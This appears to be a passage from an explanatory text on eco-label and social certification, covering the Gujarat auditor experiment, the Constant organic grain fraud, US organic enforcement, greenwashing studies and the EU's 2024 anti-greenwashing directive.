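In the coffee example, buyers who know that only 83% of labels are true will pay 14.15 for a labelled packet instead of 15. An honest producer, whose costs are 13 including the label, then earns 1.15 instead of 2.

Lenient auditing may also attract more cheats. If only 300 of the 1,000 applicants comply and 30% of the others pass, 58% of certificates go to producers who comply. A labelled packet then sells for about 12.90, and honest producers lose money despite the label. With the stricter auditors, 89% of certificates would still go to producers who comply.

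*Certification of Socially Responsible Behavior* (Mason, 2009) models certification as an imperfect test that green firms are more likely to pass than other firms. In this model, a label will probably increase the share of green goods on the market, but it can leave society better or worse off. Honest sellers' profits are also likely to vary more than without certification.

The share of rule-breakers who pass an audit is usually unknown, because estimating it requires people with no stake in the result to repeat the auditor's measurements. One experiment in India arranged such repeat measurements on a large scale.

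### Who hires the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The audits serve regulation rather than a consumer label, but, as is usual in certification, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

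Auditors needed technical degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Among plants that disclosed a price, the average was 24,000 rupees, about $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

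Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly divided all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit into two groups. The 240 plants in the comparison group went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate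 quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the comparison group, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors had also reported readings that were too high for some very clean plants, perhaps because making up a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

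The next table covers all the air and water pollutants. The first two rows are the study's estimates. The other two follow from them if auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Additional readings falsely reported as within it | 29% | 5% |
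| Share of readings over the limit that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Share of reported passes that were true | 66% | 92% |

Auditors hired by the plants they inspected reported about two-thirds of the readings over the limit as passes, far more than the 30% in the invented example. Pollution varies from day to day, which explains some of the mismatches between audits and re-checks, but that variation should produce mismatches in both directions, and these overwhelmingly favoured the plants.

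Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both the reformed scheme and the old one at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant that had not hired it than at one that had, so the result can't be explained by more honest auditors signing up for the reformed scheme. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and whether they reported it accurately depended on the terms of the job.

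The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The timing suggests that the bonuses mattered, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonuses began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at comparison-group plants after a re-check of one of their clients in that group. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable, and without re-checks an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

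Plants under the reformed audits also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

The regulator's penalties explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water in over 70% of cases. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest audits made detection more likely for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a high risk of these penalties.

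The size of the average reduction depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

This approach suits chimney pollution because a second team can repeat the measurement ten days later, but nobody can re-measure whether a foreman threatened a worker last March. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firms hired their own auditors.

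### What changes a factory auditor's report

Large clothing and electronics brands pay for thousands of factory inspections a year, so researchers can study some influences on auditors separately. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditing firms carried out the audits to check whether suppliers followed brands' codes of conduct on working conditions. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

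The researchers compared audits of the same factory with each other, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, don't affect the estimates.

| Circumstances of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| The team includes someone from the factory's previous audit team | −0.3 |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | +0.14 |
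| The team is all women instead of all men | +0.35 |
| The team has both men and women instead of only men | nearly +0.5 |
| The visit is unannounced | +0.2, possibly chance |

Experience helps as well, though each additional year adds less. A graduate degree made no detectable difference, unlike the auditing firm's own training courses.

The estimates account for how many audits a factory had been through, so they compare returning auditors with new ones at the same point in the sequence. This helps rule out the possibility that returning auditors find fewer problems only because the factory has already fixed them. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look again at the things they noticed last time, while a new team notices other problems, and that returning auditors may become friendly with the managers.

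Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody re-inspected the factories in these data, so the true number of violations is unknown, and the auditing firm did not assign auditors at random. The firm says it chose teams for their languages and availability and made sure that each had a qualified leader. That makes it less likely that it sent stricter teams to worse factories.

The effect of who pays is only about 8%, much smaller than the difference in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand usually decided who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit could not shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, letting factories choose their auditors may distort audits more than having them pay. The two studies also measure different things, since a report can list one violation fewer and still reflect badly on the factory.

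Even a small drop in reported violations matters if one of those missed is a locked fire exit. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues point out that both clearly violated the standard.

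Some violations rarely appear in audits. The article *‘Good intentions are not enough’* from ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, cites an analysis of several years of audit reports in which only 935 of 235,000 violations were specific to gender. Harassment leaves no paperwork for an auditor to check, and a worker may not want to describe it to a stranger her manager has just shown in.

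### How ordinary grain became organic

American organic certification has some of the same weaknesses. Farmers often hire their own certifiers, and in 2019 The Counter reported that inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice and seldom tested grain for pesticides. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, exploited these weaknesses for years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa called his the largest organic fraud case in American history (*Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, 2019).

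Between 2010 and 2017 Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million. Over 90% of the grain was falsely labelled as organic. In 2016 he supplied the equivalent of about 7% of the comparable organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle, so organic farmers unknowingly produced meat that didn't qualify as organic.

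Constant told customers that the grain came from his own certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. He had bought some of it from other growers, and some came from certified fields that had been sprayed with chemicals that organic rules prohibit. He also mixed organic grain with non-organic grain. Three Nebraska farmers, who received over $10 million from him, knew that he was selling their grain as organic.

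A farm visit could not reveal much of this. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) explains that an inspector could look at a small working organic farm whose crop would later be mixed with a far larger amount of conventional grain, a practice the trade calls "salting".

Comparing Constant's sales with the certified acreage supplying them could have exposed the fraud. He sold about 1.6 million bushels a year. Even at 100 bushels an acre, which is reasonable for organic corn and far more than soybeans yield, he would have needed over 16,000 acres of certified land. Inspectors are supposed to make this kind of comparison. In Modern Farmer's *Can You Trust the Organic Food Label?* (2023), a vegetable grower in Maine describes an inspector who spent a few hours walking every plot and asked how much seed the farm had bought and how much it had planted,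 harvested and sold.

Not every certifier was so thorough. A US Department of Agriculture (USDA) audit of one certifier found no verification that the quantity of crops sold matched the quantity harvested. The certifier's inspectors also did not consistently check yields, and they left parts of the quantity checklist blank.

The comparison also fails if the farmer lies about what is left to sell. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Revoked Midwest farm allegedly sold 150,000 bushels of fake "organic" corn* describes an Iowa farm that told inspectors its storage bins were empty and then sold more "organic" crop after they left, two years in a row. The state's agriculture department found out only by contacting other grain buyers. Mark Lynn Haines, apparently from the same farm, later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and conspiracy and was sentenced to 33 months in prison, according to *Sigourney Man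 Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa. He had planted treated seed, which organic rules prohibit, and hidden this from his certifier.

Constant's buyers and competitors noticed problems that his certifiers missed or did not pursue. In 2007 a Nevada company received a railcar of his supposedly organic soybeans, and a laboratory found one sample to be 20% genetically modified, much more than traces from a neighbour's field would explain. Roseboro (2021), in *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report*, recalls that Nevada's organic certifier investigated without result and that USDA did nothing. The sales that Constant later admitted were fraudulent began three years afterwards.

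Federal investigators eventually caught him after other grain producers told them that nobody could grow organic crops cheaply enough to sell at his prices. Mark Kastel, founder of the watchdog group Cornucopia Institute, told The Counter that the investigation would never have happened without those reports. Competitors knew what organic grain costs to grow, and they lost sales while he stayed in business. His certifier had less reason to be suspicious because he was a paying client.

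A judge sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $128 million. The three Nebraska farmers received between 3 and 24 months, and a fifth man, John Burton, got nearly two years (*Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison*). These penalties were heavy but came late. Constant's sales averaged about $20 million a year. If half the price of the fake grain was organic premium, he and his suppliers gained about $9 million a year. If the chance of getting caught was 5% a year, a loss of less than about $180 million would not have deterred someone interested only in money.

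### The US rule against organic fraud

Federal auditors found that USDA could not provide reasonable assurance that anyone reviewed the required documents when organic imports arrived at American ports. According to KQED's *Weak Links in the Supply Chain*, they also found that importers had sold millions of pounds of food as organic after it was fumigated with conventional pesticides at the border.

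Congress ordered changes in 2018, and USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) made them binding on businesses from March 2024. Many brokers and traders who had been exempt now need certification. Every organic import needs an electronic certificate stating its origin, quantity and type. Certified businesses must write a fraud prevention plan and keep records that make goods traceable. Certifiers must visit at least 5% of their clients unannounced each year, and at annual inspections they must check that sales are consistent with harvests or purchases.

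The import certificates have produced the clearest results. Officials reported 85% of imports as compliant in autumn 2024 (Cornucopia Institute, 2025). Jennifer Tucker, who runs the organic programme at USDA, puts the figure for 2025 at 95% in *National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board* (2026). She had already told reporters in early 2025 that up to 95% of certificates were valid, and took this as a sign that the gap for imports without a certificate had closed (The Organic & Non-GMO Report, *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule*, 2025).

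The 95% is the share of certificates that match a customs filing, so it measures paperwork. Ordinary soybeans count toward it if they arrive with a properly issued certificate, which a dishonest seller can get if some of his fields are certified, as Constant's were.

The data do give investigators leads. The USDA National Organic Program's *Organic Insider* (2026) describes how irregularities in the data led to two importers of Chinese goods, one of plant extracts and juices and the other of frozen vegetables. Both had sold imports as organic without the required certificates, and the first could not show that its products were organic. The importer's certifier found that the supplier had also broken the rules, and the supplier lost its right to sell products as organic.

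Physical tests have caught other shipments. Another issue of the USDA National Organic Program's *Organic Insider* describes how officials at the Port of Long Beach sampled pea protein because they considered it a high-risk product. One shipment carried the organic seal but had no valid certificate, and another tested positive for a prohibited substance. Customs officers turned away more than 21 tons.

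A positive test does not always mean fraud. Mexican raspberries tested positive in 2025 because the grower had used the same equipment on conventional onion fields without cleaning it properly. The grower had to give up certification of the contaminated fields and accept an extra inspection every year.

In 2025 the authorities kept about 12,000 tonnes of imports, worth about $7.7 million, from being sold as organic. Constant alone had sold about 40,000 tonnes a year. The programme resolved 700 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year and imposed $845,000 in civil penalties, or about $1,200 per complaint. This average is low partly because many complaints are minor or unfounded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025), 69% of the cases open at the end of 2023 concerned uncertified businesses that called their products organic, for example on a website,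 and only 12% concerned fraud. Most offenders simply agreed to comply. Penalties of this size will not deter anyone who has gained as much as Constant did, so deterrence depends on prosecutors.

When someone complains about a certified farm, USDA normally passes the case to the farm's own certifier. The certifier knows the farm and can inspect it quickly. But it is investigating a paying client, and finding fraud may reveal that its earlier inspections were poor. USDA can suspend a certifier that investigates badly, which gives the certifier a reason to be honest, though the Gujarat regulator had the same power over its auditors.

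Tucker also lists several remaining problems. Some certifiers take on more work than they can handle, their subcontractors are not always competent, and certifiers interpret the comparison of sales and harvests differently. Enforcement against foreign businesses is difficult. About 30% of the import certificates come from certifiers that USDA does not accredit, mostly under agreements with the European Union, Canada and Japan.

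Visiting only a sample of the farms in a large group is also in dispute. In October 2023 an American farm, Pratum Farm, sued USDA over the practice. Its *Complaint for Relief Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2023) argues that the law requires a certifier to inspect every farm every year and that the new rule unlawfully allows "spot checks".

Sampling can miss a lot of cheating. If 10 of a group's 400 farms are cheating and the certifier visits 20 at random, there is a 60% chance that it visits none of the cheats. Visiting all 400 might cost more than the premium is worth to farmers with a hectare or two each, and they would probably drop out of certification.

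None of these figures measures what share of organic certificates are true. To estimate that, someone would have to test or trace a random sample of goods, including those nobody suspects, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Two senators have proposed a law that would require testing of organic imports. Agri-Pulse's *Organic industry looks to Congress for help in boosting domestic production* quotes a leader of the Organic Trade Association, who says there is strong evidence that some countries export more organic produce than their certified acreage could yield.

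### When producers follow the rules and little changes

A certificate can be accurate even if certification has changed nothing. Suppose certified forests lose 1% of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 3%. If the certified forests are remote and would have lost only 1% anyway, certification has saved no trees. Their owners applied first because they had the least to change.

In what Deconinck and Hobeika call "reshuffling", buyers who care about forests get the wood from well-managed ones, everyone else buys the rest, and total logging stays the same. A label improves the environment only if producers change what they do or buyers switch to products that do less harm. To find out whether that has happened, researchers need to estimate what certified producers would have done without the label, usually by comparing them with similar producers who never joined.

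Deconinck and Hobeika conclude that, for environmental, social and economic outcomes alike, many studies find no discernible effect and the effects others find are usually positive. A small study can easily miss a modest improvement, so finding no effect does not prove there is none.

Certification can reduce deforestation but still protect little forest. In 2018 Kimberly Carlson and colleagues compared Indonesian palm oil plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil with similar uncertified ones, and found that certification reduced deforestation by about a third. But most certified plantations had little forest left when they were certified, so they held less than 1% of the forest remaining on the country's palm oil plantations. Certification did not reduce fires or the clearing of peat forest, which releases a lot of carbon. In Mexico, Allen Blackman and colleagues did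 not detect any effect of FSC certification on deforestation.

Organic yields are about 20% lower, so whether organic farming pollutes less can depend on whether pollution is measured per hectare or per kilo of food. Suppose an organic field leaks 15% less nitrogen into the groundwater per hectare than a conventional one. Per kilo of food, it leaks about 6% more (0.85 / 0.80 ≈ 1.06). The organic farm is better for the village well, but feeding the same number of people would put slightly more nitrogen into groundwater overall. If the organic field leaked 30% less per hectare, it would leak less by both measures. Deconinck and Hobeika also find that organic farming's environmental performance depends on context and that lower yields reduce it. An inspector can confirm that a farmer used no synthetic fertiliser without knowing how much nitrogen reached the well.

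The evidence on working conditions is thinner. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) note that it is unclear whether brands' codes of conduct and factory monitoring can raise labour standards, and they examine when improvement is more likely.

In Short and colleagues' data, auditors reported about one fewer violation at a factory's second audit than at its first, and nearly three fewer at its fourth. Some of that is probably real improvement, because managers receive a list of problems and know that the auditors will return. But managers also learn what auditors look for and which records to tidy up beforehand, so some of the decline may not reflect better conditions.

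## Greenwashing and the loss of buyers' trust

Greenwashing is making false, vague or unsupported claims of environmental merit. Unlike the certified dealers who sold ordinary grain as organic, a greenwasher doesn't need a certificate. A producer who cheats an auditor has to hide receipts or falsify records, but a seller who never hires an auditor can print "eco-friendly" on a packet and have much the same effect on buyers at almost no cost.

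A shopper who falls for a greenwashed product loses a little money, but regulators and campaigners worry more that she may also stop believing honest labels when she finds out.

### Five kinds of greenwashing

Some claims are plainly false. *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Commission, describes a detergent sold in "100% recycled plastic bottles" that were only 50% recycled plastic, and a refrigerator labelled A++ that was advertised as being in the highest energy class, which was then A+++.

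A vague claim is harder to refute than a specific one because it doesn't state a fact that anyone could check. One bottled-water advertisement promised only to "bring nature where you least expect it". Vague wording can also hide a real merit. The slogan "naturally from Ireland" didn't mention that the milk it advertised came from certified organic farms.

Other claims are true but irrelevant. Makers of aerosol sprays kept printing "CFC-free" on their cans long after governments had banned these ozone-destroying gases from aerosols, so competing sprays were CFC-free too. Some claims are true of only one part of the product. McGuinn and colleagues found pasta labelled "certified GMO-free" when the certification covered only the feed of the hens that laid its eggs, not the wheat.

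A self-declared label looks like an award from somebody else. One pizza had a green logo with birds, which suggested that the pizza itself was good for the environment, while the producer's website gave worldwide figures on responsibly sourced ingredients. Self-declared labels can be accurate, but shoppers have no outside check to rely on. The "Fair and Square" signs in a New York furnishings store, for example, may well have been true.

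The offset-based claim is the most technical of the five. A company that wants to call its product "climate neutral" adds up the greenhouse gases from making it, then pays for a project elsewhere, such as planting trees, that is supposed to absorb or prevent the same amount. The product's own emissions don't change. McGuinn and colleagues' legal experts cited "net-zero climate footprint", used for milk, as an example of a clear claim, though they were judging only the wording at that point. In 2023 a Swedish court found the phrase misleading and barred the dairy company Arla from using it for milk whose emissions Arla had offset.

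### What the Commission's studies measured

Campaigners and officials often say that over half of green claims in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded. The figure comes from a study by McGuinn and colleagues, which had two parts with very different samples.

For the first part, assessors looked at a random selection of 1,305 products in web shops and 1,616 advertisements, covering 52 kinds of product and service in 15 countries. They found an environmental claim on 80% of them. More than half of these claims were only implicit, such as a picture of a tree or a blue or green background. Explicit claims, in words or logos, appeared on 35% of the pages and advertisements. The assessors thought that 23% of all the pages and advertisements, or about two-thirds of those with an explicit claim, had at least one explicit claim that might mislead.

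The assessors doubted the text in about 7 out of 10 cases where there was a textual claim, but doubted the logo in only about 3 out of 10 cases where there was one. Their judgements were quick and subjective, and they often could not verify a claim from a web page.

In the second part, legal experts spent about a day on each of 150 claims. They checked whether each claim was clear and accurate, and whether the company had backed it with evidence. They counted a claim as misleading if it failed any of these tests.

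| Result | Number of claims out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Unclear or ambiguous | 54 |
| Inaccurate | 47 |
| Not backed by sufficient evidence | 61 |
| Failed at least one test | 80 (53.3%) |
| Failed all three tests | 31 |

McGuinn and colleagues gave priority to claims that the assessors had already marked as misleading and preferred those with no link to an official scheme, so the 150 claims were not a random sample. They wanted to understand how claims mislead, and they drew qualitative conclusions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on substantiation and communication of explicit environmental claims* (2023) nevertheless presents 53.3% as the share of environmental claims across the EU that are vague, misleading or unfounded.

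That way of choosing claims probably raised the figure, but the experts had no technical training, so they may have passed some false claims about chemistry or emissions. The "misleading" category was also broad. Of the 80 claims that failed, 13 seemed clear and accurate and lacked only sufficient evidence. A claim about organic beef failed because the packaging lacked the EU organic logo. The random sample is a better guide to how often buyers meet doubtful claims, though the legal review is more useful for understanding what is wrong with them.

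A second exercise has the same weakness. In November 2020, consumer authorities examined 344 sustainability claims on company websites. According to the European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021), they had reason to believe that 42% were exaggerated, false or deceptive. But EUbusiness reported that the 344 were "seemingly dubious" claims picked out in a broader screening. Although the Commission later cited this exercise as confirming the 53.3%, two collections of suspicious claims can't show how common such claims are.

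The best-known figure about labels is that almost half of 232 ecolabels assessed as active in the EU had weak verification or none. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) adds that 27% of the labels examined had no criteria online, 16% did not disclose how compliance was checked, and only 17% mentioned a way to appeal or settle disputes. The Commission's factsheet *Circular economy* summarizes the main finding as half of all green labels "lack verification", which counts labels with weak verification as having none.

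All these percentages are shares of labels, not of sales. The EU organic logo, which appeared on 6% of the food items in the 2020 study, counts as one label, and so does a logo that hardly any shopper has seen. If most of the weak labels are obscure, far less than half of labelled goods carry a weak label.

Campaigners also combine the figures carelessly. *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the campaign group European Environmental Bureau, states that three out of four products carry an implicit or explicit green claim and that over half of "these claims" are vague, misleading or unfounded. The second figure covers only explicit claims, not implicit ones such as a green background.

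### How bad claims could drive out good labels

The argument that greenwashing destroys honest labels is Akerlof's reasoning about used cars applied to labels. Buyers can't tell an audited label from a self-declared one, so they discount every green label and the price premium falls. Honest producers, who still pay for the costlier practice and the audit, lose money and leave the market.

In the coffee example, a green packet costs 13 to produce with its label, and buyers value a green packet at 15 and a plain one at 10. Suppose that every audited label is true, that every self-declared label is false, and that buyers can't tell them apart but know the proportion of each. If a third of the labels are self-declared, a labelled packet sells for about 13.33, and the honest producer earns 0.33 per packet instead of 2. If half are self-declared, it sells for 12.50, and she loses 0.50 per packet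 and would go out of business even if her own audit were perfect.

This can happen in a real market only if buyers cannot tell the labels apart and are suspicious enough to value them all less.

### Can buyers tell the claims apart?

The Commission's impact assessment reports that consumers appear unaware of the difference between labels with outside checks and self-declared ones. McGuinn and colleagues give more detail because they could compare assessors' first impressions with legal experts' research.

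The assessors were generally reluctant to call any claim inaccurate and mostly answered "yes" or "do not know". One accepted "eco-leather" as a clear and accurate description of synthetic shoes, although Italian rules reserve the term for material of animal origin. Another apparently believed a margarine advertisement's claim that the plants stored more carbon dioxide than they emitted, but the legal expert concluded that the plants were carbon-neutral at best.

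Some people also found the organic label on orange juice, beef and coffee unclear, even though detailed legislation governs it. Even some of the legal experts thought that "biological" detergent was organic, when the word only means that it contains enzymes.

Still, the assessors hardly ever objected to the EU Ecolabel or the EU organic logo, while they doubted about two-thirds of the items whose claims fell outside the official schemes. They had been briefed, so an ordinary shopper would probably do worse at telling official labels from other claims. Committed buyers may do better than ordinary shoppers, since the chain's customers in the Fair Trade shop experiment knew the Fair Trade label far better than American consumers in general. If the people who pay most of the premium are also the best at recognising a sound label, greenwashing will damage that label less than the coffee example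 suggests.

### Do they discount everything?

Surveys show plenty of distrust. In a 2020 public consultation, the Commission asked people whether they trusted environmental statements on products, and the average answer was 1.57 out of 4. That average exaggerates the distrust because complete disagreement scored 1 and "do not know" scored 0, so undecided people lowered it more than confirmed sceptics did. The consultation was also open to anyone, and those who chose to answer are likely to have strong opinions about green claims.

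More than half of the stakeholders in the Commission's consultations had come across misleading claims. They reported less trust in statements and logos managed by companies or private bodies, which suggests that they don't distrust all labels equally. A single low trust score can't show that greenwashing caused the distrust, since people may have been just as sceptical before.

In shops, however, buyers still responded to labels. The Fair Trade label raised coffee sales in the 26 American shops even though the country already had many unaudited green and ethical claims. It might have raised sales more in a market without them. The unaudited "Fair and Square" sign also seems to have attracted customers. If those shoppers trusted the sign less because it was unaudited, the effect was too small to cancel its appeal.

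### What happens to sales after a scandal

Greenwashing scandals can hurt firms other than the offender. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its "clean diesel" cars with software that ran the pollution controls fully only during official tests. The Volkswagen group still sold more vehicles in 2016 than any other carmaker. But diesel's share of new cars in western Europe fell from about half in 2015 to just over a third in 2018, which hurt companies that had invested in diesel.

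This fits the idea that buyers discount a whole category, but there are other explanations. Cities were planning to restrict diesel cars, so buyers worried about resale value. Road tests also showed that many other makers' diesels polluted far more than the official limits, so some of the new suspicion was well founded.

Organic food sales, by contrast, did not collapse after a major fraud case. In 2019 a judge sentenced Randy Constant for selling ordinary grain as organic on a huge scale. American organic sales grew by about 5% that year, according to the Organic Trade Association. They might have grown faster without the fraud, and most of his grain had become animal feed, so few people buying organic eggs would have connected the case with their food.

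Honest grain farmers lost money during the fraud because buyers still trusted Constant's certificates, and he could undercut anyone who followed the rules. Greenwashing hurts honest producers in the same way when customers believe it. In its 2023 proposal, the Commission pointed out that companies with reliable labels can face competitors with unreliable ones, and that consumers often can't tell the difference. Honest producers can therefore lose out when buyers trust labels too little, which lowers the premium, or too much, which lets greenwashers with lower costs collect it.

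Steady demand is thus weak evidence that labels deserve buyers' trust. Buyers may never have heard about a fraud, or they may have heard about it and reasonably concluded that most certified food is still genuine. They may also buy organic food for its taste or supposed health benefits and care little about how the audit works.

The experiments suggest that buyers trust labels without examining them. Bidders in the eBay auctions paid extra for the Fair Trade logo although all the coffee was certified, and the "Fair and Square" sign seems to have worked without an audit. This inattention can be sensible, since a premium of 30 or 40 cents doesn't justify spending an hour researching a certifier. But unexamined trust gives honest producers little security. The diesel market suggests that it can weaken across a whole category within a few years once buyers have a reason to check.

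### What EU law now bans

Misleading green claims have long been illegal in the EU under a general 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, but authorities had to assess them case by case and show that a claim was likely to affect the average consumer's decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which has applied since 27 September 2026, adds several kinds of greenwashing to a blacklist of practices for which authorities don't have to show any effect on consumers.

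| Kind of claim | Treatment since 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| False | Case-by-case assessment, as before |
| Vague, such as "green" or "eco-friendly" | Outright ban, unless the seller can show officially recognised excellent performance |
| About the whole product, but true of only one part | Outright ban |
| A legal requirement for all such products, advertised as something special | Outright ban |
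| Irrelevant for another reason, such as "gluten-free" water | Case-by-case assessment |
| Self-declared sustainability label | Outright ban |
| "Climate neutral" product, based on offsets | Outright ban |

The directive bans vague claims, which it calls generic environmental claims. A seller can avoid the ban by giving specifics clearly and prominently on the same packet or advertisement, though these must still be true. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific.

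Sellers can keep the generic wording only if they qualify for the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national ecolabel such as the Nordic Swan or Germany's Blue Angel, or the top class under another EU law, such as class A for energy. The performance must also match the wording, so the EU Ecolabel doesn't justify advertising a product as "biodegradable" if the criteria for its product group don't include biodegradability. Food producers can still use "organic", "bio" and "eco" under the separate EU rules on organic farming.

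The blacklist does not cover some common practices. A generic claim must involve written or spoken words, so a forest scene or a green background on its own is only assessed case by case. In the 2020 study, 45% of pages and advertisements had only implicit claims of this sort. The ban on offset claims covers claims about products but not companies. An airline can't call a flight climate neutral on the grounds that it pays for trees, but the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a set of non-binding answers from its staff, confirms that an offset-based claim about the airline as a whole is not on the blacklist. Authorities can still pursue such a claim as misleading.

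Promises about the future, such as "carbon neutral by 2040", now require a detailed and realistic public plan with measurable targets and the resources to carry it out. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

### What a label needs to stay on the shelf

A sustainability label is now legal only if a public authority established it or it is based on a qualifying certification scheme. The scheme's requirements must be public, and its owner must develop them in consultation with experts and other interested parties. The scheme must be open on fair terms to any company willing and able to meet these requirements. It must have procedures for dealing with violations, including suspending or withdrawing the label. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the company using the label, must monitor compliance.

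These conditions rule out a logo that a company designs and awards to itself. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company may still own the label it uses if competitors can join the scheme and a separate legal entity does the checking. Bird & Bird's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive* calls this part of the guidance "perhaps surprising".

Making auditors legally separate from the companies they audit is a modest safeguard. Auditors in Gujarat were legally separate from the factories, yet when the factories chose and paid them, they passed about two-thirds of the readings that were over the limit. The directive refers to international standards for competence and independence, but its definition of a scheme doesn't require anyone to assign auditors, pay them centrally or re-check their work.

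It doesn't set a minimum level of environmental performance either. Each scheme writes its own requirements, so a scheme with very easy ones can qualify if it publishes them and checks compliance properly. Buyers will see fewer labels that have no requirements or checks behind them, but they still won't know from the label how much a producer had to do to earn it.

Some campaigners wanted labels to be approved before use. EEB (2022) supported approval by an EU body and national authorities, which it expected to give companies more legal certainty and make enforcement easier. Under the directive, the company displaying a label must instead check for itself that the scheme qualifies, and an authority may disagree after the label is already on thousands of packets.

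### A patchy start

The EmpCo Directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had to adopt by 27 March 2026. Many were late. Sandrin-Deforge (2026) reports in *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims* that the Commission sent formal notices to 20 of the 27 member states on 28 May. Where a government has not yet adopted the law, a consumer group generally can't rely on the new blacklist against a private company, though it can use the older ban on misleading practices. Products with a logo that is illegal in one country may therefore remain on sale in another.

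Penalties will also vary by country. Debevoise's *Preparing for the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that the directive creates no new penalties and leaves each country to use its existing ones. Where fines are low, a profitable false claim may still be worth the risk.

The rules apply to old stock, including packets already on the shelves in September. Sellers can cover a banned claim with a sticker or add information at the point of sale. The Commission's answers suggest that authorities may take reasonable efforts of this kind into account when deciding which cases to pursue.

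The new rules are only ten weeks old, and much of the enforcement may come from private groups. The German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe announces in *Neue EU-Richtlinie gegen Greenwashing* that it will keep spot-checking companies and products and take legal action over violations. The first cases are likely to concern wording and missing certificates, because a banned word on a packet is far easier to find than proof that an auditor was too friendly with a client.

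### Proving that a claim is true

The EU originally planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023. It would have required companies to support their explicit environmental claims with widely recognised scientific evidence that covered any trade-offs between different effects. Independent, accredited verifiers would have checked that evidence, according to EUbusiness.

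In June 2025, when negotiations were nearly finished, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. By April 2026 the certification organisation C2C Certified (2026) was advising companies on the assumption that it had been withdrawn. The proposal never became law, so companies have neither its obligations nor its verification system.

Gros (2026) sums up the criticism in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*: companies can no longer make unfounded environmental claims, but they have no clear way to prove that their claims are true.

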